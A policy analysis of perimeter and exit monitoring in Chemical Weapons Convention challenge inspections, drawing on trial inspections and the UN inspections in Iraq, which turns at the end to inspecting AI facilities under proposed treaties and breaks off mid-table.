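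A state that leaves a truck out of the log must also make the site's other records agree with the omission. Under the Chamberlain mandate, inspectors were to request cargo manifests for all departing military and commercial vehicles. If they also asked for the papers of vehicles that had already left, they could compare these with the log. Tucker's participants expected inspectors to audit site log books, overtime sheets and invoices, and a night of unplanned loading might show up in any of them. The state would have to alter each of these records, rely on drivers and guards to repeat the same story in interviews, and hope that nobody outside its control had a picture of the truck, for example from a satellite.

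A rough calculation suggests how much independent evidence the inspectors would need to detect omissions. Suppose 60 vehicles leave during self-monitoring and the state omits three from its records. If the inspectors obtain evidence of ten departures chosen at random, they have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the missing three. With twenty departures, the chance rises to 71%. It would be lower if the state cheated carefully, because it would send those vehicles out at night and without paperwork. Electronic gate records might reveal some of these departures, but in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and the state could limit access to its computers.

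The OPCW's verdict is right in that the record cannot clear a suspect, but the record is still useful. Without self-monitoring, a state could keep removing evidence until hour 36 and never have to account for it. With it, the state must finish by hour 12, use a gap such as the strip between the two lines, or give the inspectors a document that they may be able to disprove. If the inspectors found that the document omitted a truck, they would not have proof that the truck carried chemical weapons, but they would know which departure to ask about.

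The larger weakness is that a state may not need to falsify the log to cheat. If the evidence left during the unmonitored period, every entry can be true. If a truck carries evidence out at hour 20, the state can still log the exit truthfully, because it doesn't have to record the cargo. Starting the log earlier would help with the first problem, and requiring the state to record cargo and destination would help with the second. Better cameras would not solve either problem.

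An honest state can do both voluntarily, since twelve hours is only the deadline for starting. If the accuser has a satellite image of a tanker leaving the site, a log with the number plate, delivery note and customer's address may settle the matter quickly. The British officials who ran practice inspections advised hosts to be as open as security allowed and to use paperwork that domestic law already required. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, so a state might do better to hand over its ordinary gate records than to prepare a polished dossier.

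Many sites film their gates all the time. If the state preserves the footage from the moment of notice, the footage can also cover the unmonitored period, and footage from the days before would show what normal traffic looks like. Inspectors would still have to consider whether someone had edited the footage.

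## What may inspectors do at the perimeter before they enter?

When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the inspected state's job of watching departing vehicles. At an undeclared site, the team may wait outside for three days or longer. Part X gives it two sets of rights for this period. Exit monitoring (paragraphs 25 to 31) covers vehicles leaving the site, and perimeter activities (paragraphs 35 to 37) consist mainly of using instruments and taking samples. Both can start as soon as the team arrives and continue until the inspection ends. In the Chamberlain case from Tucker's workshop, this would mean watching the gates from hour 33 to hour 192, or 159 hours without a break.

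Some of these rights are stronger than any the inspectors have inside. According to the U.S. government, the team needs the state's agreement for everything it does within the perimeter, including taking photographs and samples, interviewing staff and reading documents. Outside the perimeter, it can photograph departing vehicles and take samples without asking. For example, an inspector could take soil from the roadside opposite a factory but would have to negotiate to take it from the factory yard.

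| Activity at the perimeter | Does the team need the state's agreement? |
|---|---|
| Log, photograph and film departing vehicles | No |
| Visit other parts of the line to look for more exits | No, but an escort comes along |
| Use approved monitoring instruments | No |
| Take wipe, air, soil and effluent samples just outside the line | No |
| Inspect departing commercial and official vehicles | The team has a right to inspect this traffic, but must negotiate how much it sees of each vehicle |
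| Use other sensors, select vehicles at random or analyse samples as part of exit monitoring | Yes |
| Enter a building just outside the line | Yes |
| Inspect people, private cars that are leaving, or anything going in | Part X exempts them |

### Watching the exits

The team first finds the vehicle exits. At each one it may keep a traffic log, take photographs and record video. It may also go, under escort, to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. The U.S. government describes these as absolute rights, so the inspected state can't refuse them or insist that the team rely on the state's log.

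The escort weakens the patrols somewhat, because inspectors are unlikely to surprise anyone when the host knows where they are going and roughly when they will arrive. A fixed post with a long view avoids this problem. The Chamberlain team put one on a highway bridge, where it could see the fence along the river.

That team had four still cameras, but its equipment list included no video camera. It could probably have brought one, since the OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) lists a camcorder as already in use. The same document proposed a closed-circuit television system with infrared detectors, cameras that rotate 360 degrees and at least a month of storage. One person could run it after four hours of instruction. The OPCW wanted the system mainly to save money at plants that destroy chemical weapons, but it would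 also suit a gate that is busy day and night.

The two sides may agree on extra measures, and paragraph 27 suggests sensors, random selective access and sample analysis. The sensors would be in addition to the approved instruments, which the team may use without such an agreement. Random selective access, which British hosts used for bunkers, would let the inspectors choose which trucks to search. Suppose 40 trucks leave while the team waits outside, and two of them carry evidence. If the inspectors search ten at random, they have a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two.

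The inspectors should decide whether to search a truck only when it has reached the gate. If the host knew in advance which trucks they would search, it could put the evidence in the others. The host might still turn a chosen truck around, but the truck's load would then stay inside the perimeter, which is what the inspectors want.

Tucker's participants also talked about controlling the exits and perhaps sealing some. Part X gives inspectors no power to close a gate, so the host would have to agree. It may well do so, because each open gate also requires escorts. At Chamberlain, two of the four gates stayed sealed except when someone needed them.

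### Searching trucks

Paragraph 29, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the team the right to inspect "vehicular traffic exiting the site" on a managed access basis. According to the U.S. government, American negotiators insisted on "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" to make clear that inspectors have no right to inspect each vehicle. They were worried about the Fourth Amendment and national security, since a truck leaving a military base may carry secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The two sides must therefore negotiate what the inspectors see of a particular truck, possibly while its driver waits.

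Under the Chamberlain mandate, inspectors were to negotiate to look inside the cargo bay of every departing vehicle, vessel and aircraft, which is more than the Convention guarantees. A host with ordinary deliveries might still agree, because opening a tailgate takes a minute and refusing would look bad.

If the state doesn't give full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle isn't involved in the suspected violation, as it must for anything else it withholds. If a truck is carrying a secret radar, the state might open the rear doors, keep the radar covered and show the inspectors that there are no drums around it. For an ordinary load, a delivery note and a call to the customer would help, though a cheating state could arrange both.

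If the host doesn't want to open a truck, tracking it might be a compromise. In 1998, the OPCW proposed a tracking device that would report its position to within 25 metres, detect tampering and support sensors that detect opened doors. With the host's agreement, inspectors could attach one to a sealed truck and check later whether anybody had unloaded it on the way.

The state only has to try to convince the inspectors, and it may fail. The truck can then still drive away, because nothing in paragraphs 25 to 31 lets the inspectors hold it. They can only record its number plate and put the refusal in their report. This may deter a state that wants a clean report, but probably not one whose truck contains the only proof of a weapons programme.

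The 1991 draft of the treaty would have given inspectors much more power over traffic at declared facilities. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, 1992), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, reports that they could have searched any means of transport entering or leaving, and stopped it from leaving for as long as the inspection lasted.

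That power would have kept far more evidence in place. It could also have halted work at an innocent plant for days and kept it from shipping its finished product. Under paragraph 31 of the final treaty, exit monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the facility's normal operation. Part X doesn't define an unreasonable delay, but the rule probably allows a ten-minute check of a tanker and not a queue that makes a factory miss its deliveries.

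### People, private cars and everything going in

Paragraph 30 exempts the following from inspection:

- people and vehicles entering the site
- people leaving the site
- personal passenger vehicles leaving the site

The U.S. government understands "personal passenger vehicles" to include cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles that belong to individuals. The exemption does not cover government, military or commercial vehicles of any type. On this reading, inspectors may ask to look into a company van but not into a worker's own pickup truck, even though a pickup can carry a full drum.

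Exempting arrivals from inspection weakens the inspection fairly little, since the inspectors' main concern is what gets out. But a dishonest host could truck in cleaning chemicals, or innocent equipment to fill the space where a reactor had stood, and the inspectors could not look inside the truck.

The exemption for people and private cars leaving the site weakens the inspection more, and the reasons for it are largely legal. American police may search a car without a warrant, but Stockton pointed out that they still need probable cause to believe it contains contraband. In a challenge inspection, the suspicion concerns a site, which gives little reason to suspect a particular laboratory assistant driving home.

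Commercial vehicles have less protection from searches in the United States, especially in trades that the government already regulates closely. Stockton cites a 1991 appeals court decision that upheld a search of a truck's locked cargo compartment because safety regulation had reduced the driver's expectation of privacy. But in 1980 another court rejected a search that officials had justified under a law against overweight trucks, when they were really looking for evidence that a company was cheating its customers.

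A safety rule might therefore not cover a search for chemical weapons unless Congress explicitly linked the two. Stockton proposed that Congress do so for vehicles carrying chemicals on the treaty's lists. The study also suggested posting signs at declared plants to tell drivers that by entering they agreed to a search, and having guards repeat the message.

These ideas would have been much harder to apply to employees' cars. A July 1991 working paper had already exempted passenger vehicles leaving undeclared sites, and Stockton suggested doing the same at declared sites if searching the cars would bring no significant benefit. The final treaty exempts passenger vehicles at both kinds of site.

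Delay was also a concern, because stopping somebody at a gate can count as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment even if nobody searches the car. American courts accept brief checkpoints but consider how long a stop lasts and how diligently the officers work. One court accepted a delay of 35 minutes. Stockton wanted the treaty to limit any detention to the time it took to inspect the vehicle. The final text contains no such limit, but its exemptions mean that most people leaving a site don't have to wait for an inspection.

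Inspectors may still record the exempt cars. Paragraph 26, which lets the team log and photograph "exit traffic", makes no exception for private vehicles, and paragraph 30 protects them only from inspection. A pickup that leaves six times in one night would be on the log, and the inspectors could ask about it.

### Dozens of cars at the end of a shift

Tucker's participants discussed a trial at a commercial chemical plant that showed how these rules work at a busy gate. Dozens of vehicles left the site during a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on large trucks carrying drums and on tankers containing chemicals.

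This made sense if the inspectors were looking for chemical agent in bulk, because a tanker can hold many tonnes and most plants have few enough tankers for inspectors to check each one. It was a poor way to stop documents or small equipment from leaving, since the participants recognised that these could go out in personal cars. A host that knew the inspectors' priorities would have no reason to move them by truck.

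The final treaty exempts private cars from searches, so more time would not have solved the problem. The trial suggests that searching them would have been difficult even without the exemption. If 60 vehicles left through one gate and each search took ten minutes, a single search party would need ten hours.

Workers could remove sizeable amounts this way. Chamberlain had about 600 permanent and temporary workers. If 60 of them each drove home with 20 kilograms, they would remove 1.2 tonnes in a day, the weight of about 240,000 sheets of office paper. A government would take a real risk in trusting all 60 to keep quiet. But it might need only one trusted manager to take out a few boxes of production records, and at an AI facility a storage drive in somebody's pocket could be enough.

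The inspectors could reduce the problem by asking the host to spread departures over a longer period or to send all trucks through a separate gate. These measures would make it easier to keep a complete log and to notice a commercial vehicle trying to leave among the commuters, though neither would let inspectors search a private car.

### Working in the 50-metre band

The inspectors must do all this work within the 50-metre band outside the perimeter. Around a square site with sides of 1 km, the band would cover about 21 hectares at its full width. The U.S. government says the limit keeps inspectors out of areas that aren't part of the inspection site. For the same reason, the team may enter a building in the band only if the inspected state agrees.

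Inspectors must point all directional monitoring instruments inward. They may aim an instrument at the suspected plant, but not at an air base across the road. This prevents a state from using an accusation against one site as a pretext for studying others nearby.

The inward rule belongs to the provisions on perimeter activities, so a team could argue that it doesn't cover cameras filming exit traffic. A cautious team would film each truck from the front as it came out, without turning the camera to follow it. Either way, the inspectors have to stay in the band, so if a truck transferred its load to another vehicle around the next bend, they would have clear footage of the truck but wouldn't know where the load went.

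At a declared facility, the inspected state may choose whether the band runs inside the line, outside it or on both sides. An inside band would bring inspectors closer to the buildings, and the U.S. government thinks declared facilities usually have fewer unrelated secrets to protect.

Pointing an instrument at a site can also raise privacy problems. In Stockton's view, looking at open ground with binoculars would not count as a search under American law, but using a device that could see or hear through walls might. The study recommended approving only equipment that was highly selective for evidence of illegal conduct. A detector that reacts only to nerve agent would qualify, but a microphone that picks up office conversations would not.

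Under the final treaty, inspectors bring instruments from an approved list. The host may examine them and has a limited right to exclude some. This settles many arguments before the team reaches the perimeter, but inspectors can't use an unlisted sensor unless the host agrees.

### What a sample from outside the fence can show

Perimeter samples work best when a chemical has escaped from the site. Vapour may drift across the perimeter, rain may wash a spill into a ditch, or a drain may carry waste water out. Inspectors can look for the chemicals on the treaty's lists and for their breakdown products. If they found a breakdown product of nerve agent in a drain below a fertiliser plant, the host would have to account for it. The result would also help inspectors decide which building to visit first.

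After a positive result, inspectors still have to work out where the compound came from. The waste-treatment plant at Chamberlain handled waste from other chemical plants in the area, so a suspicious compound in its effluent might have come from one of them. Soil may contain residue from an earlier owner, and wind can bring vapour from across the road. Samples from upwind or upstream would help them identify the source, but each comparison uses up more of their laboratory time.

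A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the soil around a site can be clean even if there is a weapons laboratory inside. Sealed shells leave nothing in the soil, and a careful producer may filter the air and store the waste in drums. Small traces might also never reach the band, particularly if the host has moved the perimeter outwards.

Inspectors also can't take many samples. Tucker reports a 2002 estimate by the Secretariat that a team could realistically collect and analyse a maximum of five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection: two environmental samples (soil or wipes), two or three liquid samples, and one or two of waste water. Samples taken inside the site count toward the same total.

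Two soil samples are very few for a 21-hectare band. If contamination covered 5% of the band and the inspectors chose their spots at random, they would have about a 10% chance of hitting it. They would do better to choose places where chemicals were likely to collect, such as a drainage ditch or the ground beside a loading track. The Chamberlain team also had two hand-held chemical agent monitors, which could help it decide where to take samples for laboratory analysis.

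The main laboratory instrument is a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies the compounds in it. Inspectors need four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test the laboratory. Some compounds also need chemical treatment before the instrument can detect them. Tucker's participants advised collecting samples at least 48 hours before the end of the inspection to be sure of having results before the team left.

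The wait outside the perimeter is therefore a good time to start sampling. In the scenario, the Chamberlain inspectors spent this time watching the gates. If they had set up the laboratory on arrival and taken soil by hour 60, they would probably have had the results when the gates opened at hour 108. A team can also send samples to laboratories elsewhere, but those results will probably come too late to guide a search that lasts three and a half days.

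Later in the same case, the hosts refused to let the team sample drums that appeared to contain chemical waste and offered effluent from the waste-treatment plant instead. The inspectors found nothing suspicious in it. The offer conceded little if the effluent flowed out across the perimeter, because the team could then have sampled it in the band without permission. The drums were a better target because their contents had not passed through a treatment plant.

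Inspectors may not see the full results of the samples they take, because the hosts also demanded "blinding" software that hides part of the effluent analysis to protect trade secrets. Tucker describes five levels of blinding, and the team has to negotiate which one to use. At the highest level, the machine reports only whether a chemical on the treaty's first list is present. It doesn't identify the chemical or show how closely it matches the reference data, and the chemist can't tell whether the machine is working properly. Switching to a more informative level would in practice require a second machine.

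Blinding would also hide a new chemical agent that was on none of the treaty's lists, so the inspectors would have to send a suspect sample to an outside laboratory to find it. Tucker's participants suggested that a team offer instead to analyse everything in front of the host. The host would find that offer hardest to refuse for soil from a public roadside, which is unlikely to contain many trade secrets.

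## What have trials and real inspections shown about guarding a large site?

Several governments practised challenge inspections while they were still negotiating the Convention, and the OPCW has run its own exercises since. These trials were mostly small and short, and their hosts had nothing to hide. The closest real cases are the UN inspections in Iraq in the early 1990s. Inspectors there had stronger powers than the Convention gives, but they still could not keep evidence in place.

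### An air force depot with one gate open

West Germany held a trial challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989 (Federal Republic of Germany, *Report on a trial challenge inspection*, 1990). The depot covered about 150 hectares and had about 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. Several gates connected it to roads and railways. Its boundary must have been at least about 4.3 km long, the circumference of a circle with the same area.

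The team had five members: two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots are organised and two safety experts. None of them was assigned to watch the gates. On arrival, the team leader asked the depot commander to close every exit except the main entrance.

West Germany noted that this would be much harder in a real inspection. Closing the gates and checking that they stayed closed would take a lot of time and staff, particularly at a large site. It proposed giving inspection teams their own support staff to seal the exits and control vehicles entering or leaving through the main gate.

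The final treaty gives inspectors neither of these powers. A team may include inspection assistants as well as inspectors, but Tucker notes that the assistants must also be on a list approved beforehand and that the Secretariat can't hire outside experts for the team. The OPCW would therefore have to use its own employees to watch the gates.

The West German inspectors finished in about six hours because they thought they would learn little more by staying. They had looked at a repair unit, a unit that handled incoming and outgoing goods, and two ammunition stores. Much of the evidence that convinced them was indirect, such as the staff's clothing, the contents of the medical station and the scrapyard, and whether the depot had the rescue facilities needed to handle nerve agent safely. The Federal Republic of Germany concluded that such signs, together with simple checks, could dispel the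 suspicion with sufficient certainty.

If that is right, a team doesn't have to catch everything at the gates. A state can truck shells out overnight, but it would have more trouble removing every sign that its staff had been trained and equipped to handle them. The trial showed how an honest host can clear itself, but because the depot was innocent, it is weak evidence of how well a dishonest host could clean up. The depot had also known about the inspection for a few days before the gates closed. Six hours is less than a single shift, so nobody had to keep watch overnight or be relieved.

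When the inspectors in the trial asked about staffing and guards, their escort refused to answer on the grounds that the questions were irrelevant to chemical weapons. The refusal would matter more in a real inspection, because the team would want to know how many guards had stood at each gate and which of them had written the exit log.

### A naval base with a harbour

Spain's report (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) describes a trial at a harder site, a naval base of 400 hectares with 138 structures, including underground munitions stores, laboratories and workshops. The base lay in a deep, wooded valley that opened onto the sea. A fence surrounded the base, which had two road entrances and a military harbour.

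The inspection team again had five members, and the host's escort team had seven. A much larger group of Spanish experts came along to learn. The inspectors planned to spend at most 48 hours on the inspection.

Spain closed the exits unusually early. The original accusation gave only broad coordinates for the area around the base. The inspectors named the exact perimeter when they first met Spanish officials after arriving in the country. At the same time, Spain closed every entrance except one, which it filmed continuously. Everyone then flew to the airport nearest the base.

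The Spanish procedure would have cut the Convention's 24-hour unmonitored period to almost nothing for a host that did not know which site was under suspicion. But a guilty host would probably have guessed the site. It had up to a day between the accusation and the team's arrival, and there can't have been many places in the valley to store chemical munitions.

The two sides assumed that negotiating the perimeter would be straightforward and adopted the requested perimeter as the final one. They therefore did not test the negotiation, which in a real inspection could take three days and move the inspectors further from the buildings.

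At the base, the inspectors began with a short helicopter flight just outside the fence, looking especially for places where someone could get through. A flight was sensible on such terrain. The boundary of a 400-hectare site is at least 7.1 km long, and walking it would take most of two hours on flat ground and longer in wooded hills. The Convention lets inspectors ask for a flight, but the host can refuse.

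The team then split into three groups. One managed the inspection and searched the buildings, one took samples, and one watched the perimeter and the inside of the base. The third group monitored goods vehicles leaving by the open gate and ships leaving the harbour, and checked that the other entrance and the fence stayed closed. The team had five inspectors, so this group can't have had more than three, and at night it probably depended on cameras or the host's people.

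Spain also dealt with the risk of items being moved within the site, which exit monitoring doesn't catch. The inspectors entered only a sample of the munitions stores, so a host could have moved suspect shells from a store they had not yet visited to one they had already searched. The team planned its route to prevent this. On a large site, such internal movements may be a bigger risk than a truck leaving through the gate, because the truck has to pass an inspector.

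Sealed munitions are another difficulty at a gate, because inspectors can't just open a shell and look. The Spanish team weighed each shell it had chosen, measured the thickness of the steel with ultrasound and took a gamma-ray image. It tilted the shell by 30 degrees so that the surface of any liquid inside would show up as a horizontal line. From the image it worked out the weight of the steel and the volume of the filling, and then the filling's density:

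density of filling = (total weight − weight of steel) ÷ volume of filling

A filling density between 1 and 1.5 kg per litre would have been suspicious, because ordinary high explosives are usually denser. For example, if a 43 kg shell contained 37 kg of steel and held 5 litres, its filling would have a density of 1.2 kg per litre.

If the host agreed, inspectors could use the same method on a few shells from a departing truck, but they would hardly have time to test the whole load.

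### What the other trials add

Britain started earlier than either country. In November 1990 a defence minister, Archie Hamilton, told Parliament that Britain had finished a two-year programme of six practice inspections at government sites and had been the first country to do such practical work (Hansard, 1990). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) had reported the results that July.

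Hamilton said the programme was meant to test whether Britain could show that it complied with the treaty while protecting its secrets, and to draw lessons for the negotiations. Whether inspectors could stop a host from removing evidence is a different question. Cooper's account of the inspections reflects this, as it describes checks on people going in and out of nuclear weapons bunkers but does not mention site gates or the perimeter.

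Cooper's second example is a building where Britain designed and made parts of nuclear weapons. The hosts divided it into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them, or eight. Some of the zones didn't match the building's rooms. A search like this only works if nobody moves anything from a chosen zone to another zone before the inspectors get there, so it needs guards inside the building as well as at the site's exits.

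Several other countries held trials around the same time:

- East Germany held one at a chemical works, the subject of the German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). The UN's catalogue lists another, the German Democratic Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), under military bases.
- Czechoslovakia's trial is the subject of the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990).
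- France spent two days at an army ammunition depot in June 1990, according to a news chronology published with Cooper's article. It chose a depot that was "not particularly sensitive" and concluded that more trials were necessary.
- Britain and Germany reported on two joint inspections in February 1991, and Britain published a paper on inspections at civil chemical plants that June. Both reports are listed in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.
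- The United States and the Soviet Union reached preliminary agreement in August 1990 to hold two trials together.

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some with people from the OPCW. Tucker thought these trials were of limited use because they all used teams of about ten inspectors. A big military or industrial site might need many more, and nobody had properly examined how to organise them.

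A few findings from these trials apply to monitoring exits. At the chemical plant where a shift change sent dozens of vehicles out at once, the inspectors had to let most go unchecked. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. That would be a handicap at a gate, where an inspector may have a few minutes to read a delivery note and question a driver. In the American exercises at military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefing as uninformative as possible, so an inspection team might have to find the exits for itself.

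### How many inspectors does a gate need?

Details from Tucker's workshop show roughly how many inspectors a team would need to guard a site. The inspectors stood at the gates in pairs. Each day was to consist of eight hours of active inspection, eight of reporting and support work, and eight of rest. Keeping a pair at one post for 24 hours therefore takes three pairs, or six inspectors.

If the Chamberlain team staffed its two busy road gates and its post on the highway bridge continuously, it needed 18 of its 30 inspectors. The table shows how few gates it takes to occupy a whole team of that size, or a team of ten like those in the trials.

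| Posts watched around the clock | Inspectors needed | Left from a team of 30 | Left from a team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | Not enough |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | Not enough |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | Not enough |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | Not enough |

By this standard, the five inspectors in the West German and Spanish trials could not have watched even one gate continuously. A team of ten could watch one, leaving four people for everything else. The shortage of inspectors is probably the main reason the trials show so little about exits.

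While the team waits outside, it can spare people to watch the exits because it can't search the buildings yet. It runs short of people once it is let in. With 12 inspectors left for the search, each active for eight hours a day, an average of four would be searching Chamberlain's 50 or so structures at any time. Over the 84-hour inspection, the 12 would have 336 hours of active work between them, compared with 840 for the whole team if nobody had to watch the exits. The 12 might have to include the team leader, the deputy, the logistics officer and the paramedic.

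The true figure could be higher. At another point, the workshop's participants expected three or four groups of two or three inspectors to watch the main gate, other important parts of the perimeter and the buildings the team planned to search later. Three pairs would again require 18 inspectors over a full day, but four groups of three would require 36, more than the whole team.

Longer shifts could also reduce the number of inspectors needed. With 12-hour shifts, each post would need four people, so three posts would need 12. But the watch at Chamberlain lasted 159 hours, almost a week, and inspectors are more likely to miss something at the end of a 12-hour shift. Cameras would also help, because one person could watch several gates on a screen, although someone would still have to be nearby to look into a truck.

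Closing gates reduces the number of inspectors needed more than any other measure. The Chamberlain team carried fibre-optic and adhesive seals, which show whether anyone has opened a gate but don't stop a truck from driving through it. A two-person patrol, which takes six inspectors to staff for a full day, could check the seals on several gates, while a fixed post would take six inspectors for each gate. But the patrol might find a broken seal an hour after the truck had gone.

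In the workshop's scenario, the hosts went further and told all the workers to stay at home, which the inspectors discovered on the second day of the search. The hosts said this would give the team better access and allow it to seal every gate but one. Sealing those gates would have freed six inspectors for the search, assuming the team kept its post on the bridge.

The offer left only the manager of the complex on the site, and the inspectors had trouble finding keys to several buildings. They also could not talk to the workers on the spot, and Tucker's participants thought people might say more in an informal conversation than in a formal interview. A team should probably ask the site to close its gates but keep the key staff there.

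The workshop's advance party would have one person per entrance plus one more. That would be five people for Chamberlain's four gates, but watching them all continuously in pairs would take 24. The advance party can therefore only fill the gap until the rest of the team arrives.

Even that may be difficult. The next ten Chamberlain inspectors landed at 2.35 p.m. on the second day and were five hours away by road, so a lone inspector who had reached a gate at 11 p.m. on the first night would have waited more than 20 hours for relief. The party would need either more people or a host willing to keep most of the gates shut overnight.

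### What the OPCW has practised

The OPCW regularly trains for challenge inspections, but mostly for parts of the job other than guarding the site. In July 2017 it held a two-day refresher course with a table-top exercise, in which staff talked through the decisions they would face. The OPCW reported in 2020 that it had held refresher courses, two workshops and another table-top exercise in 2019, with help from the British foreign and defence ministries. Talking through a scenario can prepare a team leader for an argument about the perimeter, but it doesn't test whether tired inspectors will notice the right truck at night.

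The field exercises came closer to real conditions, but their scenarios usually involved a government that wanted help and so had no reason to smuggle evidence past inspectors. In Britain in July 2017, inspectors practised responding to a state that had discovered a secret laboratory, a munitions filling and storage area, and a test area on its territory. Later exercises in Romania and Serbia dealt with requests for assistance and with chemical attacks. The descriptions of exercises in the OPCW's 2018, 2020 and 2022 readiness notes don't mention guarding a perimeter or monitoring exits.

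The 2022 note lists 29 courses and exercises, totalling 1,634 participant training days, on live chemical agents, interviews, forensic work, sampling and the field laboratory. The organisation has continued to train for challenge inspections since then, but its inspectors have far more practice at recognising nerve agent than at monitoring a perimeter.

The OPCW has also been planning for smaller teams. In 2018, based on its recent missions, it adopted what it called a "leaner team" approach because smaller teams were more adaptable and disrupted routine inspections less. In 2022 it again described a focus on "compact and well-trained teams".

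This makes sense for a visit to the scene of an attack, but it works poorly at a large hostile site. A smaller team has just as many exits to watch, so it needs just as many people to watch them. If a team of 15 had to watch two gates around the clock, it would have three people left for the search. The budget crisis of 2026 will presumably make large teams even harder to assemble.

Radios could also be a problem. Inspectors posted at different gates need to talk to each other and to their command centre, using frequencies that the host assigns. As of May 2022, 111 of the 193 member states had not given the OPCW any information about radio frequencies. A host that wanted to slow the inspectors down could exploit this, although a cooperative host could agree on frequencies with the team at the airport.

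### Trucks leave while inspectors wait

The inspections in Iraq show what can happen when the host does not cooperate. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes and helped the IAEA choose which sites to inspect.

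In June 1991 an IAEA team was looking for calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that can enrich uranium for bombs. On 23 June Iraqi officials refused to let the team into part of an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. When they let the inspectors in three days later, the equipment was gone.

On 28 June the team tried to inspect another military site, near Fallujah. While Iraqi soldiers kept the inspectors out, a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment left the site. Some inspectors followed the trucks and photographed them, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air.

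The inspectors could not stop the convoy, but their pictures made Iraq's denials very hard to sustain. In early July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, and inspectors later supervised the destruction of the equipment. This is the best real example of what a record of departures can achieve, because the pictures showed that the evidence existed and that Iraq had moved it.

The episode also shows how quickly a state can move even heavy industrial equipment. Three days were enough at Abu Ghraib, and the Convention gives the host of an undeclared site about five days before it must let inspectors in.

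The Security Council responded by strengthening the inspectors' powers. Resolution 707, adopted in August 1991, demanded that Iraq stop moving or destroying material related to its weapons programmes without UNSCOM's consent. Resolution 715, adopted in October, approved a monitoring plan that gave inspectors the right to stop and search vehicles and to prevent suspect items from being moved. The Convention gives inspectors neither of these rights, which are the ones a team at a gate would most want.

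### A stand-off over a single building

Despite these powers, Iraq refused in early July 1992 to let UNSCOM inspectors into the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad, where UNSCOM believed there was an archive on banned weapons. Iraq argued that searching a ministry would violate its sovereignty. The Security Council called the refusal a material breach of Resolution 687.

The inspectors watched the building from outside for more than two weeks, over four times as long as the Chamberlain team waited. Hostile crowds gathered, and UNSCOM withdrew the team on 22 July after an attack on an inspector. Iraq allowed inspectors in only under the threat of military action. A new team entered on 28 July and found no archive.

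Nobody can tell from this whether the documents had been there. Iraq may have removed them before the first inspectors arrived, while they were watching, or in the six days after they left. The ministry was a single building in a city, so it was much easier to guard than a naval base, but the suspected evidence was paper, which people can carry out under their coats.

The stand-off suggests that planners should consider the inspectors' safety as well as their number. Inspectors at a gate are exposed and depend on the host's police to protect them. A host can therefore end the watch without using force itself, by letting a crowd become dangerous and then expressing regret. Cameras could keep recording after the inspectors left, unless the crowd tampered with the equipment.

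Iraq is an imperfect guide to inspections under the Convention, which could be easier in some ways and harder in others. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and it had not volunteered for inspections as members of the Convention do. A member accused of cheating might behave much better, particularly if it was innocent and wanted a clean report. But the inspectors in Iraq chose their own sites, could arrive with little notice and could return as often as they liked, whereas a team under the Convention gets one short visit to one site, with advance notice to the host.

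The larger difference is that when Iraq obstructed the inspectors in June 1991, the Security Council was already involved and some of its members were prepared to use force, so the inspectors' photographs mattered. An OPCW team could take equally good pictures of a truck that its host refused to open, but the pictures would go into a report for the Executive Council, where the requesting state would have to persuade other governments to act.

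## Which of these rules would carry over to an AI facility?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement gives anyone the right to inspect an AI facility in another country. Governments have so far agreed on much looser arrangements. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

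A British proposal goes slightly further. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would let independent experts check that AI developers are managing the risks, but the announcement doesn't mention states inspecting each other's facilities. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

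The technical means of verification aren't ready either. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as already usable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework whose highest level, designed to catch active deception, includes short-notice inspections and is not yet feasible.

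### What inspectors would look for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any linked group of accelerators more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

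If one state suspected another of breaking these rules, inspectors would look for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How it could leave | Could the host destroy it on site? | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared accelerators | By truck, or a few at a time by car | Yes, physically | Empty racks, large power and cooling systems, purchase records |
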